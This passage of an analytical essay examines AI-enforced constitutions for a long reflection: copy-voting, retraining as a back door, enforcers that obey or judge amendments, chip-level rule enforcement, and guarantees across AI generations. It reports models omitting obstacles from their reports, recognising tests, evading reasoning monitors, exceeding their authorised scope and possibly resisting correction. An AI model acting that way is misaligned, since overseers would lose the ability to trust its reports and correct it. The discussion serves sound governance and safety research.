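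The reloaded original has learned nothing since the founding, so it has not drifted, but someone has to brief it on the present. Suppose in year 300 a group wants to beam a copy of a mind to a receiver near another star. The original knows the charter bans launches but has never heard of such a transmission, and its answer might depend on the order of facts in the briefing. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would brief many copies differently and have them compare conclusions. If 55 of 100 copies call the transmission a launch and 45 do not, the founders' text probably does not settle the question. The enforcer could then temporarily block the transmission and ask the assembly to decide.

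Using many copies also protects against random faults. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of misjudging a case, a majority of three is wrong about 0.03% of the time and a majority of five about 0.001%. But a majority vote doesn't protect against a flaw in the original, because every copy shares it.

A system could also pass every test and behave badly only in situations that testers cannot simulate, for instance because they would take years to play out. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest supervising the system in such situations and using tools that read its internal computations. They admit that an argument that changes the system might also change the testers who study it.

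Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's last resort is to keep the systems away from unsettling arguments, which a long reflection cannot do everywhere. The reflection's enforcer has to keep its goal while the members' beliefs change, and a very narrow goal probably gives it the best chance of doing so. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it is easier to check that a system intends to do what some central authority wants than to check that it shares a complex set of values. If that authority is the assembly, acting through valid votes, the reloaded original has to judge only whether the members followed the procedure, and does not have to agree with them. Those votes would be the only endorsed source of change.

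The founders also have to choose how capable the enforcer should be. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that human-level systems would be enough for lock-in, and that a dominant institution could take its time aligning them because it could ban unaligned competitors. But a human-level enforcer might not understand what a much more capable system was doing, so the institution might have to prohibit AI more capable than its own. A reflection that relied on superintelligence to finish in ten years could not work under that ban. It would need an enforcer nearly as capable as the most capable systems, and that enforcer would be much harder to check.

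### Where the regress goes

AI enforcement does not remove the need for someone to check those who hold power over the rules, because people still have to write the rules, control changes to them and decide whether the AI is aligned.

Mistakes in the charter would last longer under a perfect enforcer. A machine that strictly enforced the text would have stopped the Americans from bypassing the Articles of Confederation and Fiji's judges from lowering the amendment thresholds in their constitution. Suppose the charter's assembly has a 2% chance each year of removing a founding error, half through lawful amendment and half through rule-breaking. The error would have a 13% chance of surviving a century. With an enforcer that stops every breach, the chance would be 37%.

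The AI enforcer also needs some way to verify that the assembly has changed the rules, such as a digitally signed message, and whoever controls the signing keys can change the rules. Retraining the AI is another way to change them, and the easiest way still sets the real threshold. If five engineers can retrain it, five people can lift the ban on irreversible acts, even if an amendment requires 67 votes. If an ordinary majority appoints the engineers, a faction with 51 seats can lift the ban without an amendment by appointing engineers who will retrain the AI.

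Whoever judges whether alignment succeeded must get it right before the handover, because a misaligned enforcer could resist correction afterwards. Convincing outsiders would also be hard, as Patell and Guest (2026) show in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which asks how the United States could assure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The rivals would have to verify that the systems they know about lack the ability or the inclination to do so, and that no secret systems exist. They would also have to check that nobody had altered the known systems, since anyone with access to a model's weights can easily undo some of the training that makes it refuse requests.

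The charter could require several rival teams to approve the enforcer. They would need different tests, because if they shared one, they would all miss any flaw it could not detect.

### Obeying, refusing or judging the assembly

The founders have to decide what the enforcer does when 67 members of the assembly vote to amend the charter. It could obey, refuse, or first judge whether anyone had manipulated the vote.

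| Event | Enforcer that obeys | Enforcer that refuses | Enforcer that judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 members declare the ban lifted | Ban stays | Ban stays | Ban stays |
| 67 members, 16 of them bribed, lift the ban | Launches begin | Ban stays | Ban stays if it detects the bribes |
| 67 members honestly vote to admit an excluded group | Group joins | Exclusion stays | Group joins unless it suspects manipulation |
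| All 100 members honestly vote to end the reflection and settle the stars | Launches begin | Ban stays forever | Launches begin unless it suspects manipulation |

An obedient AI enforcer would apply the amendment threshold exactly. If an amendment needs 67 votes, a faction with 66 would get nothing, even if the generals and judges were on its side. One more vote would give it everything the amendment rule allows, on the same day, with no soldier or official left to refuse an order. Most of the failed attempts to evade term limits met widespread popular resistance, but crowds would achieve little against police who can't change sides. The AI would also count the votes of any loyal members the faction had created, unless the charter excluded them.

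An enforcer that refuses all amendments makes the whole charter unamendable, and no court could set it aside as the court in Honduras set aside an unamendable clause. This might be acceptable for a rule against cancelling elections, but not for the ban or the membership rule.

The enforcer that judges will sometimes be wrong, though it seems to combine the advantages of the other two. Suppose 1,000 amendments win 67 votes over the course of the reflection, 100 of them through manipulation. The enforcer catches 90 of these and wrongly suspects 5% of the other 900, which is 45. A third of the 135 amendments it vetoes are then honest. It might also wrongly veto the most important honest amendments, because a sudden change of moral opinion after a new argument can look a lot like the work of a skilled propagandist.

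The founders could have the enforcer send suspect amendments to a second vote after an election instead of vetoing them. If honest majorities survive the election 80% of the time and manipulated ones 20% of the time, 36 of the 45 honest amendments pass after all, but so do 18 of the 90 manipulated ones. That trade-off is probably worth accepting for the membership rule, provided newcomers cannot vote on further admissions. It is not worth accepting for the ban, because a single manipulated amendment could be irreversible.

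### Amendable enforcement in hardware

The most detailed plans for machine-enforced rules that people can still change concern AI chips. *Part III* of a report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes chips that each contain a tamper-resistant processor. The processor can prove to outsiders what the chip has computed, or block computations that break a set of rules, such as training a very large model that has not passed safety checks. Such chips could not stop a rocket, but they might limit a faction's access to the AI it would need to seize power.

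The chips would accept new rules only if the right parties had signed them cryptographically. In the simplest version, all of a small group of major states must sign, so any of them can veto a change. Another version requires *k* signatures or votes out of *n*. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on enough votes to block a change alone, since the others could otherwise pass rules aimed at them. If a change needs 67 votes out of 100, a state needs 34 to be sure of blocking it, so at most two states can hold that many.

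Each set of rules would expire after a set period, such as three months, and the chips would then lock until their owners installed the next set. This would stop anyone from running old rules, but a state that had secretly found a way round the limits on its own chips could refuse to sign the next set and shut down everyone else's chips. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a majority of signatories extend the current rules. But with three signatories, any two could refuse an extension to extract concessions from the third. If one signature were enough, a state could agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the signing devices could number every update so that no state could approve two conflicting ones.

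They also propose a reversion point, a permanent baseline that the chips could fall back on when the rules expire. This baseline would always allow small computations, and they compare it to a bill of rights. Every state would then have less to fear from a lapse, and so less reason to give in to threats. They think such a baseline would be very hard to build into early versions.

Rules about future rules would be harder still, because the chip needs a test it can apply mechanically, such as checking a signature, a date or the size of a computation. Aarne and Petrie see no precise way to specify that future rules must not favour particular states. A limit on one type of chip may look neutral even if only one country uses that type. The charter has the same difficulty with a command such as "no amendment may abolish elections". A faction could hold elections on schedule but keep its opponents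 off the ballot, as the authorities in Benin did.

Chips could more easily apply a ratchet, a rule about future rules that lets them only become looser. Designers could create one by never forcing anyone to update, since owners would then install only the updates that gave them more freedom. But nobody could add a restriction when a new danger appeared, or make owners repair a flaw in the original rules. Aarne and Petrie can imagine using a ratchet after a major AI accident. Governments might first ban nearly all large computations on the new chips, then permit them type by type as evidence of safety came in.

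A ratchet of this kind would be disastrous for the ban on irreversible acts. If the members had a 0.1% chance each year of mistakenly allowing a dangerous launch, they would probably do so at least once in 1,000 years, and the ratchet would prevent them from withdrawing the permission before anyone used it. If the ratchet instead allowed only tightening of the ban, the reflection could never end. But the founders could apply a ratchet to the enforcer's surveillance powers, so that the assembly could reduce them but never extend them. This would suit powers that mainly help people stay in office, as long as the enforcer could still detect a launch after the cuts.

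### Guarantees across generations of AI

Chips and AI enforcers both become outdated. Patell and Guest consider whether a guarantee could survive when AI systems help to build their successors. They propose that each system refuse to help create its successor unless the successor carries the same guarantee, including the duty to pass it on. They expect this to be extremely hard, since developers cannot yet make even one generation refuse reliably.

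The number of generations matters as much as the number of years. If developers replace the enforcer every month for ten years, and each replacement has a 1% chance of losing the guarantee, the guarantee has only a 30% chance of surviving all 120 replacements. If the reloaded original catches nine out of ten failures, the chance rises to 89%. But the original would have more trouble judging each generation as the systems became more capable.

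Patell and Guest also warn that the method, if it succeeded, would by design suppress people's ability to change an AI system's goals, which many researchers think is necessary for correcting its mistakes. It could also lock in malicious or badly chosen principles. The founders of a long reflection could keep the charter's text open to correction by passing on a duty to obey valid amendments instead of the current text. But a flaw in how the system recognises a valid amendment would still pass from each generation to the next.

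### How reliable present systems are

Developers' reports from the autumn of 2026 give little reason to think anyone could yet build such an enforcer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, but being low-risk under the company's supervision is much weaker evidence than being reliable when nobody can overrule the system. According to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described using isolated test environments, monitoring and blocking safeguards alongside alignment.

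OpenAI released two newer models that month. The blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's findings that they did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. These are serious weaknesses in a potential enforcer, because the fourth step of the AI-enforced constitution depends on honest reports and on tests that the system cannot recognise. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) cites staff at OpenAI and Anthropic who say some unreleased models are even harder to control.

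### Entrenchment or expiry

A reliable enforcer would strengthen entrenchment and sunset clauses equally. It would uphold a 67-vote rule even if friendly judges were willing to let people get around it, and it would end a power on its expiry date. American agencies could keep collecting communications for nine months after Section 702 lapsed, but a chip whose rules had expired would stop working. Whether a long reflection needs rigid or temporary rules still depends on what each rule protects.

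AI enforcement gives two reasons to lower the threshold for amending most of the charter, for example to 51 votes both before and after an election. First, a high threshold partly serves as a margin against cheating, which is less necessary if the enforcer stops cheating. Second, people have escaped bad rules by breaking them, and if AI enforcement prevents that, changing the rules lawfully has to be easier. The ban should keep a high threshold, because a mistaken launch is just as permanent however well the rules are enforced.

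The enforcer's mandate is the best candidate for a sunset clause, since the people who approved it may have been wrong about the enforcer's goals. Its general powers could expire every few years unless 51 members renewed them. After a lapse, only a narrow baseline would remain, such as systems that can intercept a craft leaving the solar system but cannot strike a city. Patell and Guest discuss similar "active shields", weapons with built-in limits that let them respond to an attack but not start one. A faction that captured these systems could still block launches, but it would gain much less than it would from capturing a general police force. It is hard to turn a condition such as "aggression" into signals that a machine can detect reliably, but easier for a condition such as a craft crossing a fixed boundary.

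Someone also has to be able to switch the baseline off if it malfunctions, and whoever can do that can launch. The founders could divide control of the switch among seven regional governments. Suppose each has an independent 10% chance of being captured at some critical moment. If five must agree to use the switch, there is about a 0.02% chance that captured governments could switch the baseline off and launch, but a 2.6% chance that they could block a necessary shutdown. If four must agree, each chance is about 0.3%. A founder who trusted the machine would choose five, but on the developers' own evidence from 2026, four would be safer.
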